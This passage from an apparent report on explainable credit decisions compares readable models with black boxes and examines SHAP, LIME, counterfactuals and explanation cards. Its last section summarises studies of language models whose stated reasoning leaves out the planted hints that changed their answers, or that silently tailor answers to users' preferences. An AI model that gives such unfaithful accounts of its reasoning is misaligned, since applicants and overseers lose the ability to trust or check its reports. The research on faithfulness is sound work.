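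On the loan data, logistic regression did clearly worse than TabPFN-3. Given one borrower who defaulted and one who repaid, it ranked them correctly about 72 times in 100, compared with about 78 for TabPFN-3. But Baesens and colleagues did not test an EBM, so their results do not show what a lender would lose by using a more flexible readable model. These AUC figures also measure only ranking. TabPFN-3 underestimated the average default rate in all 14 loan datasets in the main comparison, by a mean of 1.42 percentage points, while logistic regression was almost exactly right on average. A lender who checks for this bias can correct it afterwards.

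The ranking of 51 datasets is the strongest evidence that choosing a readable model sacrifices accuracy. Elo ratings count wins regardless of their size, but the ranking also reports how far each model falls short of the best one on each dataset. On average, the best model's error was 21% lower than the EBM's and 17% lower than CatBoost's. The top model's lead over the EBM also seems to have grown. In a results table in *TabArena* (2025), which introduced the ranking, the leading entry was 277 Elo points ahead of the EBM. This lead is not strictly comparable with the current one because ratings depend on which models are included, but several of the new leaders are pretrained models like TabPFN-3.

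Rudin's argument about explanations does not depend on these figures, but they make it hard to defend the claim that readable models usually match the best black boxes when results are averaged over many datasets. The heart-attack results show that this average is still a poor guide to any one dataset.

The bank's choice of readable model also matters. In *XNNTab* (2025), logistic regression scored 0.476 on one dataset, an ordinary decision tree 0.844 and XGBoost 0.942, on an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1. A bank that tested only logistic regression would have greatly overestimated how much accuracy it had to give up for a readable model. Billa and colleagues compared 16 readable methods on 216 datasets and found no consistent ranking for yes-or-no predictions, so the bank has to try several.

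### Images, text and speech

The evidence is less mixed for images, text and speech. Baesens and colleagues call deep learning, which uses large neural networks, the uncontested leader in language and computer vision. Readable models work less well here because their inputs must mean something to a person. A photograph enters the model as millions of pixels, and a chart of how one pixel's brightness affects a loan decision would help nobody. Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky point out that even logistic regression becomes unreadable when its inputs have no natural meaning.

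Leonelli concludes that in many fields language models have removed the choice Rudin described, because "one cannot replace an LLM with a decision tree". This is true when the task is to read a file, but much less so when it is to decide a case. If a law sets four conditions for a benefit, an agency can ask about them on a form and apply a readable rule to the answers. A bank can use a black box to read the income from a photographed payslip, show the applicant the resulting figure, say $50,000, and then use a scorecard to make the decision. If the software misreads the payslip, the applicant can correct the figure before the bank decides.

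This division works less well when the useful pattern has no name. A model that detects disease in a scan may rely on faint differences in texture that no doctor has described. Limiting it to named findings could make it miss cases. The black box's accuracy may then matter more than a readable calculation, though the hospital needs to confirm on its own patients that the black box is more accurate.

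### Why the boundary is a matter of degree

*A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) sorts systems into five types by what they let officials, citizens and auditors do.

| Type | What defines it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-coded | People write the rules | Florida's ACCESS platform for public benefits |
| Glass-box | The system learns its rules from data, and experts can inspect them | A logistic regression in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, that scores the risk of child abuse or neglect from 1 to 20 |
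| Black-box | Even experts cannot meaningfully inspect the learned logic | Amazon's abandoned CV-screening system, which marked down mentions of women's colleges |
| General-purpose | Developers train it on a broad task, and others adapt it | New York City's MyCity chatbot, which wrongly told employers they could take a cut of workers' tips |
| Agentic | It pursues goals and acts over many steps | The planned version of Estonia's Bürokratt, which would work across government agencies |

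General-purpose systems are a type of black box in this typology, and agentic systems are usually built on them. An "AI agent" that a supplier offers a bank for lending is therefore normally a black box, even if it writes fluent reasons for each decision.

Rystrøm and colleagues place glass boxes and black boxes on a spectrum of complexity. A person may be unable to follow a regression with thousands of variables, even though every weight is visible. The same is true of thousands of hand-written rules that affect one another. Anyone can follow the loan scorecard, which has two inputs. With 20 inputs, an officer could probably still explain a refusal, but with 2,000 the scorecard would be too complex to follow, even if the bank still called it a glass box.

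A rule can also be clear and still discriminate. Rystrøm and colleagues give the example of a rule that refuses benefits to anyone who has been out of work for more than six months. It doesn't mention sex, but it may exclude women who took maternity leave. An auditor might suspect this from reading the rule, but would need the decisions broken down by group to find out how many women it affects.

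The researchers also argue that simple models often reach acceptable accuracy by serving the majority and neglecting minorities, and they call the underlying trade-off "a technical inevitability". In the heart-attack comparison, however, XGBoost, a black box, had almost exactly the same gap between men and women as the EBM. With one threshold for everyone, the EBM found 89.0% of men's past heart attacks but only 75.4% of women's. Removing sex from the EBM still left a gap of about 4 percentage points, because other inputs carried much of the same information. When Bin Tareaf and colleagues also adjusted the model separately for men and women, the gap fell to about 1 point, but the model raised a few more false alarms.

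Setting different thresholds for men and women closed the gap equally well, and this worked on XGBoost too. The EBM was therefore not necessary for the repair, but its charts showed the researchers how sex combined with age, general health and smoking in the predictions. A lender may be unable to use either repair. US credit law, for example, generally forbids treating applicants differently because of their sex.

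Readable models may not be easier to explain than black boxes. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) summarises a study of real policy problems by Andrew Bell and colleagues, which found that readable models had no direct trade-off with accuracy but also no inherent advantage in explainability. A bank should therefore test whether its own officers and applicants understand a model described as readable.

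### A procedure for choosing

The bank can make the choice in six steps. The same steps work for a purchased score if the bank requires the comparison from the supplier before signing the contract.

1. **Set the reading test.** The bank decides who must be able to follow the model and what they must be able to do. For example, a loan officer might have to recalculate a score from the file in five minutes and find the smallest change that would reverse a refusal. A model that officers cannot use in this way does not count as readable, whatever its type.

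2. **Fix the inputs.** The bank removes any input that would not exist yet when it makes the decision, such as a later call from a debt collector. Where the evidence is a document or an image, it asks whether software can extract named facts that the applicant can check.

3. **Compare the best of each kind.** The bank trains several readable models and at least one strong black box on the same inputs, then tests them all on more recent applications. It should compare error rates by group as well as overall, and check whether the predicted default rates match the real ones.

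4. **Count people, including those whose refusals the bank corrects.** Suppose that among 10,000 applicants the black box would wrongly refuse 600 and the readable model 650. If applicants and staff get 5% of the black box's wrong refusals reversed, 570 people still lose out. The readable model does better if they get more than about 12% of its wrong refusals reversed, because 650 × 0.88 is 572. These figures are illustrative, and the bank has to measure its own reversal rates. It cannot assume that people catch more errors when they can read the model, a question that one experiment described later in this report tested directly. The bank should count wrongly approved loans separately, since those harm both the bank and borrowers who cannot repay.

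5. **Make the black box earn its place.** If the difference is small, the bank uses the readable model. If it is large, a named person records why the extra accuracy justifies losing a calculation that the applicant can check. A black box needs less justification for something easy to undo, such as the order in which officers open files, than for a refusal.

6. **Attach conditions to a black box.** The contract should require limits on inputs and outputs of the kind Aler Tubella and colleagues describe, full records of each decision and access for an independent auditor. It should also require evidence that any separate explanation method reports what really produced the score. The bank repeats the comparison whenever the supplier replaces the model, because a new version can change both the accuracy gap and the reasons for refusals.

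## Explaining one decision of a black-box model

A bank that uses a black-box model needs separate software to explain each refusal after the decision. This account is called a *post-hoc explanation*. The software usually changes parts of the application, runs each altered version through the model and compares the scores.

There are two main kinds of explanation for a single decision. A *counterfactual explanation* gives a change in the inputs that would have produced a different decision. A *feature attribution* gives each input a number for how much it affected the output. Either can be correct and still mislead an applicant about what to do next.

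The examples here reuse the loan scorecard because it is simple enough to check by hand. The score is income plus twice the balance, both in thousands of dollars. The applicant scores 50 + 8 = 58 and needs 78. Suppose the explanation software can run the scorecard but cannot see its formula. The scorecard and all loan figures are invented.

### The nearest application the bank would approve

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed counterfactuals as a way to explain a decision without describing the model's logic. The search starts from the applicant's data, x, and looks for the closest altered application, x′, that the model would approve:

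minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≥ t

Here f is the model's score, t is the threshold and d is a measure of distance. To let standard software do the search, Wachter and colleagues minimise

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′),

where y′ is the score the applicant needs. The first term is a penalty for missing that score, and the second is a penalty for moving away from the applicant's real data. The software increases λ until the score of x′ is close enough to y′. It also repeats the search from several random starting points, because a single search can settle on an answer that is not the closest.

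For the loan applicant, the advice depends on how the bank measures distance.

| Distance measure | Nearest approved application |
|---|---|
| Total change in dollars | Income $50,000, balance $14,000 |
| Straight-line distance | Income $54,000, balance $12,000 |
| Total change, with each input divided by its typical spread | Income $70,000, balance $4,000 |

The straight-line distance for adding $4,000 to income and $8,000 to the balance is √(4² + 8²), or about 8.9, which is shorter than the 10 for changing the balance alone. The last row divides each change by a typical spread, assumed to be $15,000 for incomes and $3,000 for balances. A $20,000 rise in income then counts as 20 ÷ 15, or about 1.3, and a $10,000 rise in the balance as 10 ÷ 3, or about 3.3.

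All three answers are true, but the first would lead an applicant to save, and the last would lead them to look for a better-paid job. The EU's top court has suggested that a counterfactual can sometimes be enough to explain a decision, so whoever picks the distance measure may also decide what the applicant's legal explanation contains.

Wachter and colleagues suggest the last measure as a sensible starting point, partly because it tends to change only a few inputs. They tested several measures on a neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, undergraduate grade average and entrance exam score. For one student with a 2.7 grade average, one version of the search using plain squared distance raised the average to 8.4, on a scale that usually ends at 4. With the scaled measure, the grade average stayed at 2.7 and the exam score rose from 18.3 to 34.9.

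For the two Black students among the five examples, the search also changed their race to white. The students could not act on that advice, but it revealed that the model's predictions depended on race. Newer methods generally prevent such answers. *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?* (2026), for example, keeps protected traits fixed during the search. Fixing these traits makes the advice usable but hides the evidence of discrimination, so an auditor should run a second search in which race can change. If the second search finds a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged, that still does not prove that race was irrelevant.

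### Dividing the score among the inputs

The best-known feature attribution method is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. It uses the *Shapley value*, a formula from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Here the inputs are the players, and the payoff is the difference between the applicant's score and a reference score. The value for input i is

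φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

The sum covers every set S of inputs that leaves out i, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and n is the total number of inputs. The term v(S) is the model's average score when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the others have reference values. In effect, the software switches the inputs from reference values to the applicant's values one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change in score when input i is switched.

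Suppose the reference is an average applicant with an income of $60,000 and a balance of $10,000, who scores 80. Two inputs have two possible orders, and each order gets half the weight.

| Order | Change from income | Change from balance |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 80 to 70: −10 | 70 to 58: −12 |
| Balance first | 68 to 58: −10 | 80 to 68: −12 |
| Average (Shapley value) | −10 | −12 |

The two values add up to −22, which is 58 − 80. For a weighted sum like this one, Lundberg and Lee give a shortcut that multiplies each weight by the input's difference from its average, so the values are 1 × (50 − 60) = −10 and 2 × (4 − 10) = −12.

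The order matters when inputs interact. Suppose the model also gives a 10-point bonus to anyone with an income of at least $60,000 and a balance of at least $10,000. The average applicant then scores 90, and the Shapley values become −15 for income and −17 for the balance, because the method splits the missing 10 points equally between the two inputs. Raising the applicant's income to $60,000 would gain only 10 points, not the 15 an applicant might expect from the Shapley value, because the balance would still be too low for the bonus.

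Lundberg and Lee show that Shapley values are the only additive attributions with three properties. The values add up to the output, an absent input gets zero, and an input's value cannot fall if the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before. SHAP is less objective than this result makes it look, because someone still has to choose the reference. If the bank instead compares the applicant with an approved customer who also scores 80 but has an income of $70,000 and a balance of $5,000, the values become −20 for income and −2 for the balance. The total is the same, but the main reason for the refusal has changed from the balance to the income.

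*Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026), which studies reasons for credit refusals, also notes that figures that add up exactly do not show that the reference was appropriate. It warns that grouping inputs can leave the reason for a refusal unclear. If the largest number belongs to a group called "revolving credit", the applicant still doesn't know whether the problem was a high balance, a low credit limit or heavy use of that limit.

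### LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), described by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), approximates the model near one case. The software makes many altered copies of the case, records the model's output for each and gives more weight to copies closer to the original. It then fits a simple weighted sum to the results, and the sum's weights are the explanation. On the scorecard, a version that varies the dollar amounts would return about 1 for income and 2 for the balance. LIME can be very useful for finding faults. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a text classifier that was 94% accurate at telling posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and found that it relied on irrelevant words such as "Posting" and "Host". An explanation is *faithful* if it shows what really produced the output. They acknowledge that there may be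 no faithful weighted sum if the model's output bends sharply even close to the case, and suggest measuring the fit and showing it to the user. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) adds that the fitting process itself introduces uncertainty.

### Advice that is true but fails

A more complex model can make a correct counterfactual useless. Suppose the supplier's model follows the scorecard, except that it has learned from a few old defaults to reject anyone with a balance above $15,000 and an income below $55,000. The bank tells the applicant to raise the balance to $14,000, at which the model would approve the loan. To be safe, the applicant saves until the balance reaches $16,000, and the model rejects the application again. The applicant reasonably assumed that extra savings could not hurt, but that was never part of the explanation.

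The nearest counterfactual also leaves no margin for error. A balance of $14,000 gives a score of exactly 78, so a $100 drop in income would put the applicant back below the threshold. With a balance of $14,500, the applicant would stay at or above the threshold even if income fell by $1,000. Most applicants would probably prefer this safer target, although it requires a larger change.

Some search methods, called robust methods, try to build in this margin. *Evaluating Counterfactual Explanation Methods on Incomplete Inputs* (2026) compared them with other methods on applicants' data with gaps. With one value missing, the median rate at which the advice remained valid was 0.856 for the robust methods and 0.713 for the others. Even the robust methods failed often enough that a bank should check each piece of advice before sending it.

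The applicant's other circumstances may also change while they follow the advice. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, point out that such explanations assume a change in an input corresponds clearly to an action a person can take. Someone who changes jobs to earn more will also have spent less time with their current employer, which many lenders count against them. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) summarises the problem as the difference between telling people where they need to get to and how to get there.

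The model may change too. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when applicants follow the advice and the lender then retrains the model on data that includes them. It defines advice as *performatively valid* if the retrained model still accepts everyone the original model would have accepted after following it. A lender that can't guarantee this could promise to honour its advice for a year, or at least give the advice an expiry date.

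### Different reasons for the same decision

An exact Shapley calculation needs one average score for each combination of inputs. Six inputs have 64 combinations, but 20 have more than a million, so the software often works from random samples. In an example from *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026), two runs of the same software produced substantially different explanations of a credit refusal, even though the model was highly confident about it. Condensing the reference data into a few typical cases made repeated runs agree more, but the explanation could then differ sharply from the one based on the full data. A bank that only checks whether repeated runs agree could therefore miss an error that appears in every run.

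Retraining the model can change the reasons as well. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) compared SHAP rankings across models trained on Taiwanese credit card data. The most and least influential inputs tended to keep their ranks, while those in the middle often moved. The study used one dataset and one type of model, but it gives lenders good grounds to be more careful with the third and fourth reasons in a refusal notice than with the first.

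Plausible reasons are not evidence that the model learned anything sensible. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier on breast cancer data to 96% accuracy, then trained the same classifier on random labels. The SHAP explanations of the two were hard to tell apart.

### What an explanation reveals about other cases

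Better software would not remove all these problems. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) proves that common explanation methods can reveal nothing certain about how a complex model treats other cases.

Under their definition, the recipient of an explanation starts with some knowledge of the model, such as that it is a decision tree with at most five levels. The applicant's score rules out every such tree that would have given a different score, and the explanation may rule out more. An explanation is *informative* if it also narrows down what the model could predict for other applicants. It is uninformative if, for essentially any finite group of other applicants, every pattern of predictions that was possible before the explanation is still possible after it.

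| Method | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient (how steeply the output changes with each input) | Any smooth function | The slope is limited and cannot change too fast |
| SHAP | A decision tree of any depth | The tree's depth is limited |
| Counterfactual from an ordinary search | A decision tree of any depth, or any continuous function | The tree's depth is limited, or the output has a known maximum slope and the explanation includes the counterfactual's score |
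| Counterfactual that is provably the nearest | Neither of these | Always, for the types of model they studied |

The SHAP calculation for the loan applicant shows how this can happen. It used the model's scores for four applications, which combine an income of $50,000 or $60,000 with a balance of $4,000 or $10,000. An income of $50,000 with a balance of $14,000 is not one of them, so a complex model could approve or refuse that application without changing the Shapley values of −10 and −12. Using thousands of reference applicants adds more applications to the calculation, but apart from the model's overall average, the result still depends only on those that share an input value with the applicant. A very deep tree can isolate those applications and give any score to the others.

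Günther and colleagues show that collecting any finite number of additional explanations does not help. SHAP is also uninformative for additive models if their curves can jump without limit. An additive model is still a glass box even then, because a person can read the whole curve, while a single SHAP value gives only one point on it.

The nearest counterfactual is the exception because it covers a whole region. To be the nearest, it requires that the model refuse every application closer to the applicant's own. Practical search software finds a close counterfactual but does not normally prove that it is the closest. Even with that proof, the applicant learns only that smaller changes would have failed, and larger ones might fail too.

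The proofs cover only tabular data and allow for models far more erratic than a bank is likely to use. They also concern only what a recipient can rule out for certain. An applicant might still make a good guess, which the researchers leave to future work. The researchers also accept that explanations help with exploring data and finding bugs. But the applicant has no way of knowing how erratic the bank's model is. The supplier knows or can find out, so it is fair to make the supplier responsible for saying how far an explanation applies.

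### How a supplier could pick a convenient explanation

Metikoš's worry that companies will choose reassuring explanations is well founded, because a decision usually has many possible explanations. Using a common black-box model, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 counterfactuals for each person in a German credit dataset. For one typical person, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model also worked for a second model that had reached the same decision. The supplier can also choose the explanation method, its settings, the reference data and the model itself. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou, 2023) warns that providers could use this freedom to give whichever explanation benefits them.

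Routine data preparation can have the same effect without any intent to deceive. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) explained one person's result from a model that predicts income. SHAP ranked age as the most important input when it was given in years. When they grouped ages into bands for the explanation, age fell to fifth, although the model had not changed. A lender worried about an age discrimination claim could present the second ranking and describe the grouping as ordinary practice.

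Someone who controls the model can also manipulate its explanations. *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2021) shows that a designer can do this with several common counterfactual methods. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reviews experiments in which SHAP and LIME gave fair-looking explanations of models that discriminated.

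Bordt and colleagues conclude that an examiner who can run the model should ignore the explanations and test the model directly. That is good advice for an auditor looking for discrimination, who can compare thousands of decisions, but it doesn't help an applicant who cannot run the model and needs to know what happened in one case. The auditor should also check a sample of the explanations sent to applicants, because applicants act on them.

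In law, having to give reasons makes a human decision-maker think more carefully, supports fair procedure, respects the people affected and strengthens the decision-maker's authority. *The Case Against Explainability* (Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach, 2023) argues that explaining an AI system to the people it affects achieves only the last of these, because a model does not reconsider its decision when someone asks for reasons. The argument is strongest when nobody at the bank reads the explanation. A loan officer who has to check it before signing a refusal may still think again. That does not mean the explanation gives the applicant enough information to get the decision overturned.

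### Explanation Cards

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) proposes that providers attach a short card to each explanation, stating which conclusions are valid. The figures in the loan example come from the paper's opening case, in which a 32-year-old applicant learns that a balance of $14,000 would have been enough. The applicant plans to earn an extra $5,000 a year and save it, reaching the target at 34. This plan, and any advice the applicant gives friends, rely on three assumptions.

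| Assumption | What the applicant believes | What the provider has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | A balance above $14,000 also works, and so does a higher income | Whether the score stays at or above the threshold however far the input rises |
| Stability of the counterfactual | The advice still works at age 34 | Whether there is a range for each input, with the counterfactual inside it, in which the model approves everyone |
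| Stability around the input | Similar applicants need a similar change | Whether there is a range around the original application in which the model refuses everyone, but would approve them all after the same change |

Monotonicity fails in the example with the exception for balances above $15,000. The advice is safe for balances from $14,000 to $15,000, provided income does not fall below $50,000. Adding $10,000 also works for a similar applicant who starts with $4,500, but not for one who starts with $6,000. A card listing these limits would have stopped the applicant from saving too much. It would also have exposed the strange upper limit, which the bank would then have had to defend.

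Günther and colleagues prove that, for continuous models, a counterfactual is informative if it has either kind of stability and uninformative if it has neither. Monotonicity alone is not enough to make it informative. The proof holds even when the range is tiny, but a tiny range is not enough for an applicant, so the card must state how large the range is.

The ranges are easy to calculate for a decision tree. Every application that reaches the same endpoint, or leaf, gets the same result, so the conditions on the path to that leaf define the safe range around the counterfactual. To find the range around the input, the software shifts this safe range back by the recommended change and keeps the part that overlaps with the applicant's own leaf.

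The main example uses a decision tree trained on the South German Credit data, with amounts in Deutsche Marks (DM). The card gives the applicant four pieces of information:

- The system refused the loan because the applicant has no savings. Opening a savings account and saving 100 DM would change the result.
- This advice holds as long as savings stay above 100 DM and the applicant does not open a checking account. Housing and other loans make no difference.
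- Changes in other circumstances, such as the applicant's job or number of dependants, could alter the decision.
- The same reason and advice apply to similar applicants who are under 26.5 years old, have no checking account and have savings below 100 DM.

The card is much more useful than the bare advice to save 100 DM, though its second point is easy to misread. The guarantee does not cover what happens if the applicant opens a checking account, so the model might approve or refuse, but an applicant could think that opening one leads to a refusal. A better card would read "we have not checked what happens if you open a checking account", or the provider could run that case and report the result.

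A second card, for a tree that predicts income, is similarly odd. It recommends a master's degree and a 32-hour week, but the advice holds only if the person's education does not go beyond a master's.

Both examples use decision trees, which are the easiest models to apply the method to. Applicants also need it least for these models, because a person could read the rules of a small tree directly. For a model that combines hundreds of trees, finding a safe range takes more work, and the range may be very small.

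### A card for a medical diagnosis

The SHAP card is for a doctor who uses a model to predict heart disease. In the example, a 43-year-old patient has a SHAP value of −0.22 for age. A chart of many patients shows that these values rise with age and reach zero at about 53. The doctor might conclude that patients of a similar age have similar values, that this patient's predicted risk would be higher at 53, and that predicted risk generally rises with age.

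The first conclusion holds only if similar patients have similar SHAP values. The other two hold only if the model is approximately additive, so that changing age does not also change the SHAP values of other inputs. For one patient, the chart for age sloped upwards, but the model's prediction fell as age increased. The researchers suggest that the effect of other inputs, such as chest pain during exercise, may have depended on age.

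The provider builds the card in four steps:

1. It finds the 50 patients most similar to this one and lists the ranges they cover. In the example, these include men aged 29 to 62 with a resting blood pressure of 112 to 160.
2. It plots their SHAP values for age and fits a curve through them.
3. It varies each patient's age within the range, keeps everything else fixed and records how the model's prediction changes.
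4. It draws dotted lines around the largest and smallest changes.

If the dotted lines are close together, the doctor can read the curve as roughly the effect of age on the prediction. If they are far apart, the card carries a warning that the chart does not show this effect. The lines come only from the patients in the sample, so another patient within the same ranges could fall outside them.

If other inputs add an average variance of at most ε to each input's SHAP value within the region, some additive model is guaranteed to approximate the real one there with a mean squared error of at most d²ε, where d is the number of inputs. This guarantee weakens quickly as the number of inputs grows, and with ten inputs the limit is 100ε.

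Günther and colleagues did not test the cards on applicants or doctors. They leave it to future work to study what people naturally conclude from explanations and whether the cards reduce mistakes. They admit that the SHAP card is more technical and hope that someone will develop a simpler one. The mathematics supports the statements on the cards, but there is no evidence yet that a refused applicant would understand a list of conditions better than one sentence of advice.

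### A checklist for the supplier

A bank can put these requirements in its contract with the supplier.

1. **Fix the method in advance.** The supplier records the explanation method, its settings, the distance measure and the reference data before it explains any decisions, and gives a reason for each choice. It tells the bank before changing them.
2. **Test each counterfactual.** *Fair Recourse for All* (2026) lists four criteria: the change reverses the result, produces realistic values, stays close to the original and involves only things the person can change. The supplier runs the altered application through the same model version that made the decision.
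3. **Go past the target.** It also tests higher balances and incomes, small drops in other inputs, and changes that time will bring, such as the applicant's age. It adds a margin if the advice only just works.
4. **Offer a choice.** Where possible, the applicant gets at least two routes, such as one that changes only the balance and one that changes only income.
5. **State the limits.** The explanation says within what ranges the advice holds, what the supplier has not checked and when the advice expires.
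6. **Name the reference for every attribution.** "Your balance was low compared with the average applicant" is clearer than "balance: −12". The supplier never presents the number as the points the applicant would gain.
7. **Repeat the calculation.** It uses new random samples and at least one other reasonable reference. If the order of the main reasons changes, the notice should not rank them.
8. **Give an auditor access.** The auditor can run the model, check explanations that applicants have already received and let protected traits vary in the search.
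9. **Report failures.** If the supplier cannot find an explanation that passes these tests, it tells the bank and does not send the most plausible one. A person then has to decide the case without relying on the score. If this happens often, the bank should not use the model to refuse loans.

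## Judging the explanations that language models and agents give

SHAP, LIME and counterfactual searches all use separate software to explain a black box. A language model can write its own explanation. Suppose the bank stops buying a score and instead gives the applicant's whole file, including payslips, bank statements and a covering letter, to a language model that recommends approval or refusal. When the loan officer asks why it recommended a refusal, the model writes a clear paragraph about the low balance. (This arrangement is invented, like the rest of the loan example.)

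When a bank asks a language model to explain its recommendation about an applicant, the explanation is much easier to read than a SHAP value, and it may be correct. But it comes from the same black box as the recommendation, and a language model can write fluent reasons whether or not they affected the result. The bank needs other evidence for these reasons before it repeats them to the applicant.

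### Reasoning text, justifications and logs

The bank may hold three records of one refusal, each of which is evidence of something different.

| Record | Where it comes from | What it is evidence of | What it does not show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning text, or chain of thought | The model writes it before its answer | The facts and steps the model put into words on the way to the answer | That nothing else affected the answer, or that every step mattered |
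| Justification | The model writes it after the answer, often because somebody asks | The case that can be made for the answer, which a person can check against the file | What produced the answer |
| Log | The software around the model records each input, document and *tool call* (a request from the model to another program) | What happened, in what order and with what result | Why the model took a step |

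A language model generates each word from the words before it, so the reasoning it writes before an answer can affect that answer, unlike a justification it writes afterward.

Barez, Wu and colleagues give a simple example of a misleading justification in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026). Researchers traced how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku computed 36 + 59 internally. It combined a rough lookup, for adding something near 36 to something near 60, with a separate calculation. When the researchers asked how it had reached the answer, the model described adding the digits and carrying, a correct method taught in school, but did not mention the lookup.

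Some justifications misstate what is in the applicant's file. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) tested models on pairs of equally qualified candidates. Some justifications described the two as equal but then cited "better formatting", although the résumés looked much alike. A recruiter could catch this by reading both résumés. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an audit of hiring systems, checks stated reasons against the résumé in this way, but it states that passing this check does not show that an explanation matches the model's internal computation.

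### The planted-hint test

*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) distinguishes two faults in a model's explanation of its answer. An *incomplete* explanation omits a factor that influenced the answer, and an *unsound* one cites a factor that did not. In the paper's example, a model compares two applicants for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman, and favours the woman by 74% to 26%. If her sex affected the result and the explanation mentions only her problem-solving skills, the explanation is incomplete. If those skills made no difference, it is also unsound.

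The standard test of faithfulness looks for incomplete explanations.

1. The tester runs a case and records the answer.
2. The tester adds something that should not matter, such as a hint at a particular answer or a sentence about the applicant's religion, and runs the case again.
3. The tester keeps only the cases in which the answer moved the way the hint pointed.
4. A person or another model checks whether the reasoning text in those cases mentions the hint.

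The result is a simple fraction:

mention rate = changed answers whose reasoning mentions the hint ÷ all changed answers

Suppose the bank adds the line "the branch manager expects this application to fail" to 1,000 files. The recommendation changes to a refusal in 80 of them, and the reasoning mentions the line in 20 of those 80. The mention rate is 25%, and the other 60 applicants would get an explanation that leaves out what changed the result. The bank should also run some unchanged files twice, because a language model can give different answers to the same question by chance.

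Miles Turpin and colleagues made the problem widely known in 2023. According to Barez and colleagues, Turpin's team ordered the options in multiple-choice prompts so that the correct one was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose the option in that position even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models' explanations never mentioned the ordering.

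In 2025, researchers at Anthropic led by Yanda Chen tested models trained to write long reasoning before they answer. When a hint had changed the answer, it appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning only 25% of the time and in DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time. When further training led a model to exploit hints more often, they appeared in its reasoning less than 2% of the time.

### Newer measurements

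*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight (publicly downloadable) reasoning models on 498 multiple-choice questions with six kinds of hint. In 10,276 of the 35,856 runs with a hint, the models changed their answer to the one the hint suggested. Their reasoning mentioned the hint in 69.7% of those cases, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models did not reliably mention the hint more often.

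How often the reasoning mentioned a hint depended heavily on the kind of hint. It mentioned a supposedly leaked answer key 79.4% of the time, a professor's opinion 53.9%, and a claim that the model had given the same answer before only 35.5%. This is worrying for a bank, because a note of an earlier refusal in an applicant's file could similarly influence the model's decision and often go unmentioned.

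The rates also depend on how the researcher measures them. A second method of judging the same cases gave 82.6% instead of 69.7%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice its 2025 figure. Young attributes the increase to more explicit hints, a broader definition of a mention and possible changes to the model. A contract that requires "90% faithful explanations" therefore means very little unless it also specifies the hints and the judging method.

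Young also compared the reasoning with the final answer that a user sees, using a rougher keyword count. About 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0%. Young suggests that the models suppress the information, although a short answer will leave out most of the reasoning anyway. Either way, a bank that receives only the final answer misses most of these warnings about the hint.

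Agents raise a further problem because they collect much of their information through tools. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open-weight models 5,000 prompts containing clues to a user's preferences, such as their politics, and 100 without clues. The clues appeared in the user's message or in a tool's output. Some stated the preference outright, while others were raw emails or notes from which the model had to infer it. The researchers then checked whether the model's reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer to the preference.

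On all 15 models, the reasoning recorded this decision less often when the clue came from a tool, and less often when the model had to infer the preference. To find how often the answer followed a preference with no such record, the researchers calculate

silent tailoring = share of answers that follow the preference × (1 − share of those whose reasoning records the decision).

If half the answers follow the preference and the reasoning fails to record that decision in 40% of those, the rate of silent tailoring is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20% of all cases. The actual rate was 3 to 21 percentage points higher when the clues came from tools than when they were in the user's message.

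Telling the model to name the source of every relevant fact did not reliably help. The instruction narrowed the gap on seven models and widened it on four. On four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because silent tailoring became more common for clues in the user's message. The questions concerned matters such as refugee policy, so the rates do not apply to lending. But the bank's model would also receive most of an applicant's file as raw documents, and the reasoning recorded least in that condition.

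### Hidden factors in decisions about people

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, applied the same idea to loans, hiring and university admissions. They tested seven models on 2,500 synthetic loan applications, 1,336 pairs of résumés and job descriptions, and 1,500 synthetic student applications. One language model read a few applications and proposed attributes that might affect decisions. Another wrote two versions of each application, one that emphasised the attribute and one that removed or reversed it. The model under test then decided both. The size of the effect is

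Δ = approval rate with the attribute − approval rate without it.

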